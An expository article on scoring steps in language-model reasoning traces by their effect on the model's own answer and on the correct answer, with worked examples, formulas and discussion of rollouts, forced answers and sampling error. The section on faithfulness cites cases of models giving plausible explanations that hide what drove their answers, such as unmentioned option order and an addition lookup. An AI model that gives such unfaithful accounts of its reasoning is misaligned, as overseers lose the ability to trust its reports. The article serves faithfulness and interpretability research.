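# Scoring reasoning steps by their effect on a model's own answer and on the correct answer

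## What does it mean to score a reasoning step by its effect on an answer?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, often write out their working before they give an answer. This working can run to hundreds of sentences, and researchers have looked for ways to tell which ones affect the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a competition geometry problem. The model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup. Let me check again." Eighty-five steps later it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." The first remark did not change the probability of the model's final answer, but the second, which uncovered a sign error in the placement of one point, raised it from about 52% to about 94%. A reader would probably take both for the same kind of remark, a doubt followed by a check.

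A *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the text that a model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The trace starts with the definition of a perimeter, uses Pythagoras' theorem to calculate the hypotenuse, √(25 + 144) = 13, and ends with the sum 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. It has six *steps*, and the final answer is 30 cm.

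The boundary between reasoning steps is a matter of convention. Du and colleagues split the text at blank lines, so each step is roughly a paragraph. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, split it at the end of each sentence. Under the blank-line rule, the small Qwen3 models that Du and colleagues studied write from dozens of steps to more than a hundred. With "thinking mode" on, in which the model reasons at length before it replies, they write hundreds of steps and sometimes more than a thousand.

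A *prefix* is the prompt together with all the steps up to some point in the trace. A language model picks each next word partly at random, so one prefix can lead to many different endings. Researchers can therefore have the model continue from the same prefix many times, each time until it answers. Each continuation is a *rollout*. If 26 of 50 rollouts from a prefix end in a certain answer, the model has about a 52% chance of reaching that answer from that prefix.

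### Value and advantage

Du and colleagues take their definitions from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. They treat the prefix as the state $s$ that the model is in, and the next step as an action $a$. First one fixes a *target answer*. A completed trace earns a reward of 1 if it ends in the target answer and 0 if it ends in anything else. Three quantities follow:

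- The value $V(s)$ is the probability that a rollout from the prefix $s$ ends in the target answer.
- The value after the step, $Q(s,a)$, is the same probability once the step $a$ stands at the end of the prefix.
- The advantage is the difference between the two:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

In the geometry example, the remark about point A has $V \approx 0.52$, $Q \approx 0.94$ and an advantage of about 0.42. The earlier remark about the problem setup has an advantage of about zero. A negative advantage means the step made the target answer less likely.

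The value before a step averages over everything the model might write next. Suppose a model halfway through a problem will continue in one of two ways. With probability 0.25 it writes a step that sets up the right equation, and 90% of rollouts from there reach the target answer. With probability 0.75 it writes a step that starts a clumsy expansion, and only 30% do. The value before the step is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45. If the trace contains the equation, that step has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45. If it contains the expansion, the advantage is 0.3 − 0.45 = −0.15. Weighted by the probability of each step, the advantages always sum to zero. So the advantage compares the step the model wrote with what it would have written on average at that point.

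A step's score therefore depends on the text before it and on how the particular model tends to continue. The same sentence can have a large advantage at one point in a trace and none at another point or in a different trace. The remark about point A would get a smaller score with a stronger model that would have found the sign error from almost any prefix.

These probabilities cannot be computed directly from the model, since each is a sum over an enormous number of possible continuations. Du and colleagues estimate them by sampling 50 rollouts from every prefix and taking the share that reaches the target answer. The estimates are noisy, so a small difference between two neighbouring prefixes may be due to chance.

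The value is easy to confuse with the probability that the model gives the target answer when it is made to stop reasoning and answer at once. An answer obtained this way is called a *forced answer*. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) names the two quantities for the case where the target is the correct answer. The "verdict" is the value, the probability that the final answer will be correct if the model continues. The "commitment" is the probability that a forced answer would be correct if the model were stopped now. The two are equal at the end of the trace but can differ widely before then. In the triangle problem, a model stopped right after naming Pythagoras' theorem may well guess the perimeter wrong, although nearly every rollout from that point would reach 30 cm.

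### Two target answers

The definitions leave the target answer open, and Du and colleagues name two natural choices. One is the answer the original trace ended with, which makes the advantage the *own-answer score* (they call it self-advantage). The other is the correct answer to the problem, which makes it the *correct-answer score* (they call it correctness-based advantage). Both scores use the same formula and the same rollouts, and differ only in which rollouts count as successes.

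To explain what the model did, use the own-answer score. If a model has answered 32 cm to the triangle problem, explaining why requires finding the steps that led to 32, and knowing that the correct answer is 30 does not help with that. Well before long reasoning traces existed, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that tests of whether an explanation reflects a model's reasoning should not use human-provided correct answers, because wrong predictions need explaining just as right ones do. They added that using the correct answer brings in people's expectations of what the model ought to have done. Their examples were mostly other kinds of explanation, such as heat maps over the words of an input, but the same argument applies to reasoning steps.

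Scalena and colleagues made the same choice for the same reason. They measure the point at which a model settles on its eventual answer, and they ignore whether that answer is correct so that correctness does not confound the result. But correctness still affects which traces they include. They drop every trace in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and every trace in which the reasoning raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. Their findings therefore apply to reasoning that helped.

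The correct-answer score has a different purpose, which is to identify the steps that helped the model get the problem right. A developer who wants a model to do better at mathematics has little use for steps that made a wrong answer more certain, except as something to train away. The developer therefore has to score steps against the correct answer, whatever answer the model gave.

The own-answer score can only be computed for a finished trace, because its target is the answer the model gives. It doesn't require an answer key, so it also works for questions on which people disagree, such as whether someone behaved badly in a quarrel. The correct-answer score does require an answer key, but it can be computed for an unfinished solution, and its target is the same for every trace on a problem.

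In the geometry example, the trace ended in the correct answer, so the rollouts that matched the model's own answer were also the correct ones. The rise from about 52% to about 94% therefore holds for both targets.

The two scores come from separate lines of research. One tests whether models use the reasoning they write, and includes the early truncation and corruption experiments in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Lanham, Chen and colleagues. The other automatically grades solution steps in mathematics. Math-Shepherd, a method published in 2024, used rollouts to score these steps without human graders.

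### Faithfulness, accuracy and plausibility

Each line of research judges traces by a different standard, and both standards are easily confused with a third, the ordinary reader's. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a trace reflects what actually produced the model's answer. *Accuracy* concerns only whether the final answer is right. *Plausibility*, in Jacovi and Goldberg's usage, is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) similarly defines a plausible explanation from a language model as one that is coherent with human reasoning and understanding.

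A text can be plausible without being faithful. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct choice was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and their traces contained detailed arguments for the wrong options but no mention of the order.

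Accuracy does not bring faithfulness with it either. When Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it solved sums like 36 + 59, they found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for numbers of roughly that size. Asked how it had got its answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying, as schoolchildren learn to do. That description is plausible, and it leaves out the lookup. (The model gave it on request after the sum, so this is strictly a case of an unfaithful explanation and not of an unfaithful trace.)

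The reverse case is a trace that reflects what the model relied on but leads to a wrong answer. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, distinguish faithfulness from what they call validity, the correctness of the steps themselves, for this reason. Lanham and colleagues produced something close to this case when they inserted a false percentage into a trace and the model continued the calculation from it and chose the wrong option.

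A correct answer can also follow a trace that no careful reader would accept. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with the triangle example, in which a model incorrectly calculates the hypotenuse as 16. Later, without explaining the change, it adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides and gets the correct perimeter.

An explanation can be plausible and help people judge a model's answers without being faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a thought experiment about a system that explains each answer by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and they would make better decisions as a result. But they would learn nothing about how the model reached its answers,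 because the highlights are arbitrary.

The correct-answer score is evidence about accuracy, since it measures how far a step moved the model toward the correct answer. The own-answer score is evidence about only part of faithfulness. Barez and colleagues give four conditions for faithfulness: the steps must make a difference to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the reasoning, the trace must disclose all the critical causes, and the reasoning should be sound. They waver on the last condition, since a model can reason badly and a faithful trace would then have to show it. The separation that Nwadike and colleagues make is cleaner. A large own-answer score is evidence for the first two conditions, because it means that the model became much more likely to reach its final answer with this step in place.

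The score is much less useful for judging disclosure. Every rollout starts from the same prompt, so an influence in the prompt, such as the order of the options, affects the rollouts both before and after each step. Suppose someone adds the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the triangle problem, and the model copies it into its last step without mentioning where it came from. If the model would otherwise often have worked out the sum itself, that step correctly gets a high own-answer score, because writing it settled the answer. But the score does not show that the figure came from the prompt.

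Both scores depend only on the answers that rollouts end with. No human or model judges whether a step reads like good reasoning, so two remarks as similar as those in the geometry trace can have scores that differ by 0.42.

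## When do the two scores agree, and when do they diverge?

The own-answer score and the correct-answer score are identical at every step of a trace that ends in the correct answer. The model's own answer is then the correct answer, so the same rollouts count as successes for both scores. This holds for estimates as well as for the true probabilities, as long as both scores use the same rollouts and the same rule for when two answers match. (A grader that accepts 0.5 for 1/2 when it checks correctness, but not when it compares a rollout with the original answer, would create a difference where there is none.)

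The scores can therefore differ only on traces that end in a wrong answer. On those traces, one value is the probability of reaching the model's wrong answer from a given prefix, and the other is the probability of reaching the correct answer from the same prefix. A rollout ends in at most one answer, so the two values sum to at most 1. If 94% of rollouts from a prefix reach the model's wrong answer, at most 6% can reach the correct one.

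On a wrong trace for a yes/no question where every rollout gives a readable answer, the two values sum to 1, so the two scores are equal in size and opposite in sign. Most mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, and a step can also move probability to or from those. At any step of a wrong trace, the two scores therefore sum to the total probability that the other answers lost.

In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) sample 16 rollouts from each of a series of prefixes of a trace. They record the share that reaches each answer, with a separate category for rollouts that give no readable answer. Each of the two scores follows a single answer in these distributions.

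### A wrong trace, step by step

In this invented example, a weak model's final answer to the triangle problem from the previous section is 32 cm. The triangle has legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, and its correct perimeter is 30 cm. Each row gives the probabilities after that step.

| Step | 30 cm (correct) | 32 cm (model's answer) | All others | Own-answer score | Correct-answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
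| Start | .50 | .20 | .30 | | |
| 1. "I need all three sides, so first the hypotenuse." | .60 | .30 | .10 | +.10 | +.10 |
| 2. "The hypotenuse is about 15." | .15 | .80 | .05 | +.50 | −.45 |
| 3. "Let me check: 25 + 144 = 169." | .45 | .50 | .05 | −.30 | +.30 |
| 4. "Or is the 12 cm side the hypotenuse?" | .30 | .30 | .40 | −.20 | −.15 |
| 5. "The perimeter is 32 cm." | 0 | 1 | 0 | +.70 | −.30 |

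Both scores are positive at step 1. The step made answers such as 17 cm, the sum of the two legs, less likely, which made both 30 and 32 more likely. The step was sensible, but it still brought the model closer to its eventual wrong answer. A positive own-answer score in a wrong trace is therefore not a sign that the step contains a mistake.

Step 2 contains an error. A hypotenuse of 15 makes the perimeter 32, so the own-answer score is positive and the correct-answer score is negative. Step 5 has the same signs but no new calculation. It only states an answer, at a point where the model could still have given a different one. These signs can mean that the model made an error at the step or that it settled on a wrong answer there, and one has to read the step to know which.

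At step 3 the signs reverse, with a negative own-answer score and a positive correct-answer score. The model has worked out 169, whose square root is 13, and the correct answer regains much of the probability it had lost. The model then fails to follow this up. This combination of scores marks a correction that made the right answer more likely but did not last.

Both scores are negative at step 4, which means that the step made the model less settled on an answer. The step raised the possibility that the 12 cm side is the hypotenuse, which would make the third side √119, or about 10.9 cm, and the perimeter about 27.9 cm. This doubt moved probability to 27.9 cm and away from both 30 and 32.

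One score can also be zero while the other is large. Suppose a step leaves the probability of the correct answer at .05, raises that of the model's own answer from .30 to .90, and lowers that of another wrong answer from .65 to .05. The correct-answer score is 0 and the own-answer score is +.60, because the step only shifted probability from one wrong answer to the other.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues have names for whole traces of this kind. They call an answer dominant if no other answer is more probable, and they sort wrong traces into four groups:

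- never discovered: the correct answer is never dominant;
- escape: it is dominant at the start but not at the end;
- failed rescue: it becomes dominant on the way and then loses its lead;
- stochastic miss: it is still dominant at the end, but the model happens to sample a different answer.

The triangle trace is an escape. Du and colleagues use a stricter test, under which a value is high only if it is confidently above one half. With 50 rollouts, that requires a share of at least .64. The correct answer's share peaked at .60 in the triangle trace, so they would class the trace as never high. If it had peaked at .70, they would have classed the trace as one that reached a high value and lost it.

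### Adding the scores along a trace

Write $p_t(y)$ for the probability that a rollout ends in answer $y$ after $t$ steps of the trace. The score of step $t$ for that answer is $p_t(y) - p_{t-1}(y)$. When one adds the scores of all $T$ steps, every value in between cancels:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[p_t(y)-p_{t-1}(y)\big] = p_T(y)-p_0(y)$$

In the example the own-answer scores add up to 1 − .20 = +.80, and the correct-answer scores to 0 − .50 = −.50.

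The last value is always 1 for the answer the trace ended with and 0 for every other answer. The own-answer total is therefore 1 minus the starting probability of the answer the trace ended with. On a wrong trace, the correct-answer total is 0 minus the starting probability of the correct answer. The content of the steps affects only how each total is divided among them.

This matters most on hard problems. If a model reaches the correct answer in 2% of rollouts from the prompt, its wrong traces have a correct-answer total of −.02, while their own-answer totals may be .80 or .90. No step in such a trace can have a large correct-answer score unless the model becomes likely to reach the correct answer partway through. This is one reason to expect more large correct-answer scores in correct traces than in wrong ones. Du and colleagues found them several times as common in correct traces in the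 smallest model they tested.

Later steps can cancel the effect of an earlier one. In the triangle trace, the slip in step 2 scores +.50, but after step 4 the probability of 32 cm is back at .30, where it stood before the slip. The largest own-answer score in the trace belongs to the step that merely states the answer, even though the figure of 32 came from the slip. To judge whether a step's effect lasted, one has to look at the values that follow as well as the step's own score.

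### The average score of a step

Advantages sum to zero when weighted by the probability of each possible next step, so the expected correct-answer score is zero at every prefix. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a short proof of the general rule, which holds for any target fixed before the model samples the step.

The own-answer target is not fixed at that point. It is whichever answer the trace will end in, and the next step helps to decide which one that is. The expected own-answer score follows from the definitions. Let $p(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ before the step and $p_a(y)$ its probability after a step $a$. Once the model has written $a$, the trace ends in $y$ with probability $p_a(y)$, and in that case the own-answer score of the step is $p_a(y) - p(y)$. Averaging over the answers and over the possible steps gives

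$$\mathbb{E}_a\sum_y p_a(y)\big[p_a(y)-p(y)\big]=\sum_y\Big(\mathbb{E}_a\big[p_a(y)^2\big]-p(y)^2\Big)=\sum_y \mathrm{Var}_a\big(p_a(y)\big)$$

The first equality holds because $p_a(y)$ averages to $p(y)$. The result is the sum of the variances of the answer probabilities after the next step. Variances cannot be negative, so the expected own-answer score cannot be either. It is zero only if no step the model might write would change the probability of any answer.

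The previous section's example shows why the two scores differ. The model writes either the right equation, which gives it a 90% chance of answering correctly, or a clumsy expansion, which gives it a 30% chance. Suppose there is only one possible wrong answer, and that before the step it has a probability of 55%, compared with 45% for the correct answer.

| Next step | Trace ends | How often | Correct-answer score | Own-answer score |
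|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation | correct | .225 | +.45 | +.45 |
| Equation | wrong | .025 | +.45 | −.45 |
| Expansion | correct | .225 | −.15 | −.15 |
| Expansion | wrong | .525 | −.15 | +.15 |
| Weighted average | | | 0 | +.135 |

The expansion lowers the chance of a correct answer, and most traces that contain it end with a wrong one. In those traces, the wrong answer is the target, so the same step gets a positive own-answer score. In general, a step that makes an answer more likely also makes that answer more likely to become the target.

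The expected own-answer score is nearly the same quantity as what economists call suspense. In *Suspense and Surprise*, Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015) study how a mystery novel or a sports match keeps its audience interested. They say a moment has more suspense when the variance of the audience's next beliefs is greater. Similarly, the expected own-answer score is high at a prefix where the model's answer depends heavily on the next step.

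A positive average own-answer score is therefore no evidence that the model reasoned well, or even that it reasoned at all. A model could write filler for fifty steps, pick one of two answers at random in the next step, and then stick to it. That step would have an own-answer score of +.50 in every trace. The score would correctly locate where the model settled on its answer, even though the model had no reason for the choice.

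### How much there is to credit

The same reasoning gives the expected total for a whole trace. A trace that ends in answer $y$ has an own-answer total of $1 - p_0(y)$, and this happens with probability $p_0(y)$. The expected total is therefore

$$\sum_y p_0(y)\big[1-p_0(y)\big]=1-\sum_y p_0(y)^2$$

For the triangle problem, with starting probabilities of .50, .20 and .30, the expected total is 1 − (.25 + .04 + .09) = .62. This treats all the other answers as one. If they were three separate answers at .10 each, the expected total would be .68.

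The expected total of the correct-answer scores is zero because positive and negative scores cancel, but their squares do not. *BRIAR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *TRACE* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) both prove that the squared changes in the probability of success add up, on average, to $V(1-V)$, where $V$ is the initial probability of success. For the triangle problem, that is .50 × .50 = .25.

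Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive the same rule for a person who revises her beliefs rationally until she learns the truth. They illustrate it with the chance of getting two heads from two tosses of a fair coin, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero, a squared change of 1/16. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, and the squared changes add up to 5/16. The average is 3/16, which is .25 × .75. They also extend the rule to more than two possibilities by adding up the squared changes for all of them. For answers, the expected sum is $1-\sum_y p_0(y)^2$ again, so the expected own-answer total equals the expected squared movement of all the answer probabilities together.

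Three starting points show how the two scores differ in what they leave to credit:

| Probabilities at the start | Expected own-answer total | Expected sum of squared correct-answer scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correct .50, two wrong answers at .20 and .30 | .62 | .25 |
| Correct .95, one wrong answer at .05 | .095 | .0475 |
| Correct .02, eight wrong answers at .1225 each | .88 | .0196 |

In the second row, the model nearly always gives the same answer, so steps get little credit under either score. Nineteen in twenty traces have an own-answer total of .05. A step in one of them could still get a large score if the model first moved away from its usual answer and then came back, but this is rare. At least half of the traces in which the probability of the usual answer falls to .50 or below end in the other answer. Only 5% of all traces end in the other answer, so at most 10% can fall that far.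 Consistent with this, Du and colleagues find fewer traces with consequential steps on easier sets of problems. The scores are low because the answer is predictable, so the figures would be the same for a model that gave one particular wrong answer 95% of the time.

The third row is a problem that the model almost never solves but gets wrong in many different ways. The correct-answer score has almost no effect to measure here, but the own-answer score has a large one, because the steps in each trace determine which of the many wrong answers it reaches.

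Yang and colleagues and Zou and colleagues use this result to decide where to run rollouts during training. Both favour prefixes from which success is uncertain, since rollouts that all have the same outcome leave nothing to compare. Yang and colleagues also claim that no remaining step can carry genuine credit once the probability of success approaches 0 or 1. This is strictly true only when the probability is exactly 0 or 1. At a probability of .05, a single step can still take the model to the correct answer, though this can happen in at most one case in twenty.

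Even a value of zero depends on the model that produces the rollouts. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026), a paper on training models that control robots, notes that a success probability of zero means certain failure only if the model continues in its current way, with the attempts or time that remain. The correct-answer score also averages zero only if the model itself samples the steps, with the same settings as the rollouts. If a researcher inserts a step or takes it from another model, its expected correct-answer score can be anything.

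### Averages over only correct or only wrong traces

The expected correct-answer score is zero across all the traces a model produces, but not across only those that end correctly. In the example with the equation and the expansion, 45% of traces are correct, and half of these contain the equation, although the model writes it only a quarter of the time. The equation has a score of +.45 and the expansion −.15, so the average among correct traces is .5 × .45 − .5 × .15 = +.15. Among wrong traces it is about −.12.

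The general expressions come from the same calculation as before. If $V$ is the probability of a correct answer at a prefix and $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of that probability after the next step, the average correct-answer score of that step is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}}{V}\ \text{ among correct traces}\qquad\text{and}\qquad -\frac{\mathrm{Var}}{1-V}\ \text{ among wrong traces}$$

The average step therefore looks helpful if we keep only the correct traces and harmful if we keep only the wrong ones. The own-answer score is positive on average for the same reason, since its target is always the answer the trace eventually reached.

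The scores of individual steps remain accurate whichever traces one keeps. A step with a score of +.45 did raise the chance of a correct answer by .45. But the average over a selected group of traces can misrepresent the effect such steps generally have. Suppose a researcher collects only correct traces and finds that the steps in which the model doubts its work average +.05. This does not show that doubting helps, because in correct traces an ordinary step also has a positive average wherever the next step can make a difference. The bias is larger on hard problems. If the model starts with a .05 chance of a correct answer, the step scores in a correct trace add up to +.95, but if it starts at .95, they add up to only +.05.

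Less obvious kinds of selection can have the same effect. Scalena and colleagues set a 0.5 threshold for including a trace, so the total change in confidence in their data is large and positive by construction. Du and colleagues exclude the 19% of thinking-mode traces that have more than 600 steps. If long traces end in a wrong answer more often than short ones, as seems likely, this also tilts the averages towards correct traces.

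Selecting steps by their own content does not cause this bias. The correct-answer score depends only on the prefix and the step, so we can average it over all the steps in which a model doubts its work, as long as the traces include failures in the same proportion as the model produced them. In the example, averaging over all traces gives +.45 for the equation and −.15 for the expansion, which are the true effects of the two steps.

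## How is a step's effect measured, and how reliable is the measurement?

Researchers can measure a step's effect with rollouts, which both scores use, or with forced answers, which the model gives when made to stop reasoning and answer immediately. Forced answers take far less compute, but the two methods can identify different steps as important.

### Forced answers and rollouts

A researcher forces an answer by cutting the trace off, adding the marker that normally ends the model's reasoning, and writing the first words of an answer for the model to complete. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) repeats this after every step, producing a series of answers from the one the model gives without any reasoning to the one it gives after the whole trace. Each answer is only a few words long. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sets a limit of 64 tokens, where a token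 is a word or part of a word.

A rollout takes much longer than a forced answer because the model has to write out the rest of its reasoning each time. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes resampling rollouts as infeasible for deciding, while a model is in use, whether it has reasoned for long enough. The researchers instead train probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. The probes' confidence closely follows the accuracy of forced answers, so a probe can stand in for a forced answer and takes less compute. This does not establish whether the probes' confidence also follows the share of rollouts that reach a given answer.

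*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) used both methods on the same traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a DeepSeek reasoning model. The researchers ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and picked ten that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each of the ten, they kept one correct and one wrong trace. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. At each sentence, the researchers collected 100 forced answers and 100 rollouts. They also had GPT-4o sort the sentences into eight types, such as planning, recalling a fact, computation and "uncertainty management", which covers doubts and changes of course.

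With forced answers, computation sentences changed the answers most. With rollouts, planning and uncertainty sentences had larger effects than computation or fact-recall sentences, although computation was the most common type, at a third of all sentences. The rollout results were similar in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

A likely reason is that a computation puts a number in the text that the model can use if it has to answer at once. A plan supplies no number, but it determines which computations come next, and once it is written they are often nearly certain to follow.

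One of the ten problems asks how many binary digits, or bits, the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal (base 16) digit corresponds to four bits, so the model first calculated 5 × 4 = 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count, so the correct answer is 19. From sentence 6 to sentence 12, the share of rollouts that reached 19 fell steadily as the model's reasoning moved toward 20. In sentence 13 the model wrote "maybe I can calculate the value of 66666₁₆ in decimal", and the share rose sharply, the largest effect of any sentence in the trace.

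Forced answers missed the effect of sentence 13. When the model had to answer right after that sentence, its text contained a calculation that gave 20 and an idea for checking it, but nothing that gave 19. The decimal value, 419,430, appeared in sentence 32. The model noted that this lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹ and reached 19 bits in sentence 41. Forced answers could show the change only once the arithmetic was under way, so the effect would be attributed to the arithmetic rather than to sentence 13.

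Bogdan and colleagues also list five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13 when they resampled from that point. Two led to the correct answer, including another proposal to convert the number to decimal. Three led to a wrong answer, including "Let me think about the conversion process." The effect therefore seems to have come from the plan rather than its exact wording.

Forced answers are therefore useful for finding when the model could stop reasoning, but they are a poor guide to how a step affected the answer the model eventually gave.

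*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that studies using rollouts estimate what a prefix leads to, but not its value compared with having no prefix. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success at the start and 60% after 4,000 tokens of reasoning. Those tokens seem to have helped, but starting over with 4,000 extra tokens available might have done as well.

The results also depend on the sampling settings. Bogdan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, and Du and colleagues at 1.0. A higher temperature makes the model's choice of words more random, so the same step could get different scores at the two temperatures.

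### Measuring the change without a target answer

Bogdan and colleagues do not follow the probability of a single answer. They compare the whole distribution of answers before a sentence with the distribution after it, using the *KL-divergence*, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If $p(y)$ is the share of rollouts that end in answer $y$ before the sentence, and $q(y)$ is the share after it, then

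$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The result is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Du and colleagues object that, because it has no target answer and no sign, it does not show whether a step moved the model towards the answer of interest, and that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate it.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a trace on the hexadecimal problem ends in the correct answer, 19, so the own-answer and correct-answer scores are the same. Before a certain step, the probabilities are .50 for 19 bits, .45 for 20 and .05 for 21. The table gives three possible effects of the step.

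| Effect of the step | 19 bits | 20 bits | 21 bits | KL-divergence | Advantage for 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the two wrong answers | .50 | .05 | .45 | .88 | 0 |
| Makes 19 more likely | .90 | .09 | .01 | .51 | +.40 |
| Makes 19 less likely | .10 | .81 | .09 | .51 | −.40 |

The swap has the highest KL-divergence, although it doesn't change the chance of answering 19. The other two steps have equal KL-divergences, although one helps and the other harms.

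*Thought Anchors* is inconsistent about what it measures. Bogdan and colleagues introduce their measure as the extent to which a sentence causes the answer to be incorrect. In a summary on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Bogdan and Macar write that a sentence is important if it changes the average accuracy. The paper's graphs also plot accuracy, because the researchers find it more intuitive, but the analyses use the KL-divergence. The rise in the graph at sentence 13 is therefore effectively a correct-answer score, while the ranking of planning above computation uses neither that score nor the one for the model's own answer. Planning sentences may rank higher partly because they move probability from one wrong answer to another. Little probability can move that way on a problem with only two likely answers, such as this one.

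Noise biases the estimated KL-divergence upward. The estimate can never fall below zero, so a step with no effect still tends to get a positive figure, and averaging over many steps doesn't cancel the errors as it does for an estimated advantage. With 100 rollouts on each side of the step and five possible answers, that figure averages roughly .04, about what a real shift from .50 to .64 in the probability of one of two answers would give. If an answer turns up before the step but never after it, the formula divides by zero, so the estimate needs some correction.

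### Filtering out similar steps

Rollouts from the prefix before a step often begin with the same step again. If the model would nearly always write that step, the rollouts "without" it mostly contain it, and comparing them with rollouts that include it is a poor measure of the step's effect. Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only the rollouts whose first sentence differs enough in meaning from the original, and compare those with the rollouts that contain the original sentence. They measure similarity with an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, and they keep rollouts with a similarity below 0.8. They call the result *counterfactual importance* and use it to rank sentence types.

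Du and colleagues prove how the filtered and unfiltered versions are related when the measure is the advantage. If $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the model writes step $a$ after prefix $s$, the difference between writing $a$ and writing anything else is

$$A_{\text{filtered}}(s,a)=\frac{A(s,a)}{1-\pi(a\mid s)}$$

For example, suppose the model writes a particular step 90% of the time, and 80% of rollouts reach the target answer after that step, compared with 30% after any other. The value before the step is .9 × .80 + .1 × .30 = .75. The advantage is therefore .80 − .75 = .05, while the filtered difference is .80 − .30 = .50. The advantage is small because the model usually writes this step. The filtered difference measures how much the success rate would change if the model wrote a different step, which happens 10% of the time.

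Du and colleagues object that filtering makes the estimate very noisy when nearly all the resampled steps resemble the original, because almost no usable rollouts remain. In the example, only about ten of the 100 rollouts remain, so the 30% could easily come out as 15% or 45%. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this problem for sentences with fewer than ten dissimilar replacements. When they resampled planning and uncertainty sentences, the model often wrote something different, but computation sentences changed little, so the figures for computation rest on fewer rollouts.

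They also suggest that the unfiltered measure may overestimate the effect of sentences that the model would have written anyway. But if the similar replacements lead to the same answers as the original, the unfiltered measure underestimates their effect, because including those replacements can only bring the two distributions closer together.

Similarity is a matter of judgement. The threshold of 0.8 is the median similarity between original and replacement sentences in the data, so about half of all replacements count as different regardless of their meaning. Du and colleagues chose not to use the filtered version in their experiments, partly because it is hard to say when two steps are different unless any change in wording counts. The filter also checks only the next sentence, and the model may make the same point a few sentences later. The resilience measure in *Thought Branches* addresses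 this problem.

### Checks from inside the model

Bogdan and colleagues compared their resampling results with two measurements of the model's attention, the mechanism through which each new word draws on earlier ones. First, they looked for attention heads (parts of this mechanism) that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. These heads attended most to planning, uncertainty and self-checking sentences, and little to computation. Second, they blocked all attention to one sentence and recorded how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence.

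The results agree only loosely with resampling. The effects of blocking correlated positively with those of resampling in 19 of the 20 traces, with an average correlation of .20, or .34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The average for the attention heads was .22. In these comparisons, resampling measured how much a sentence changes the chance that a particular later sentence appears. So the checks support the idea that some sentences shape the rest of the trace, but they don't confirm any sentence's effect on the final answer.

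*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) criticises the resampling method for using a lot of compute and for being less local than blocking. Every rollout replaces the text that followed the step, so resampling can't show how the step influenced the sentences the model originally wrote after it. This matters less for a score that concerns only the final answer.

### Sampling error

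Even with the right quantity and no filter, the estimates are noisy. If the true values before and after a step are $V$ and $Q$, and each estimate uses $n$ rollouts, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{n}+\frac{Q(1-Q)}{n}}$$

With 50 rollouts per prefix and both values near one half, the standard error of the estimated score is 0.10. A step that has no effect will then get an estimated score above +0.10 or below −0.10 about a third of the time.

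Du and colleagues calculate that a comparison of two such prefixes can reliably detect only effects of about .28 or more. "Reliably" means that the test detects a real effect 80% of the time and wrongly reports one 5% of the time when the step has no effect, which requires an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. The noise is smaller when the value is near 0 or 1, and from a value of .10 the detectable effect is about .17. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts, so detecting an effect of .10 near one half would take about 392 rollouts at each prefix, nearly eight times as many. Math-Shepherd used eight rollouts per step, which gives a standard error of .25.

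Sampling error is unlikely to explain the score of about .42 for the remark about point A in the geometry trace, since that score is more than five standard errors from zero. The earlier remark's score of about zero would be less certain if it came from only two prefixes. When the probabilities being compared are near one half, an estimate of zero is compatible with a true effect of up to about .2 in either direction.

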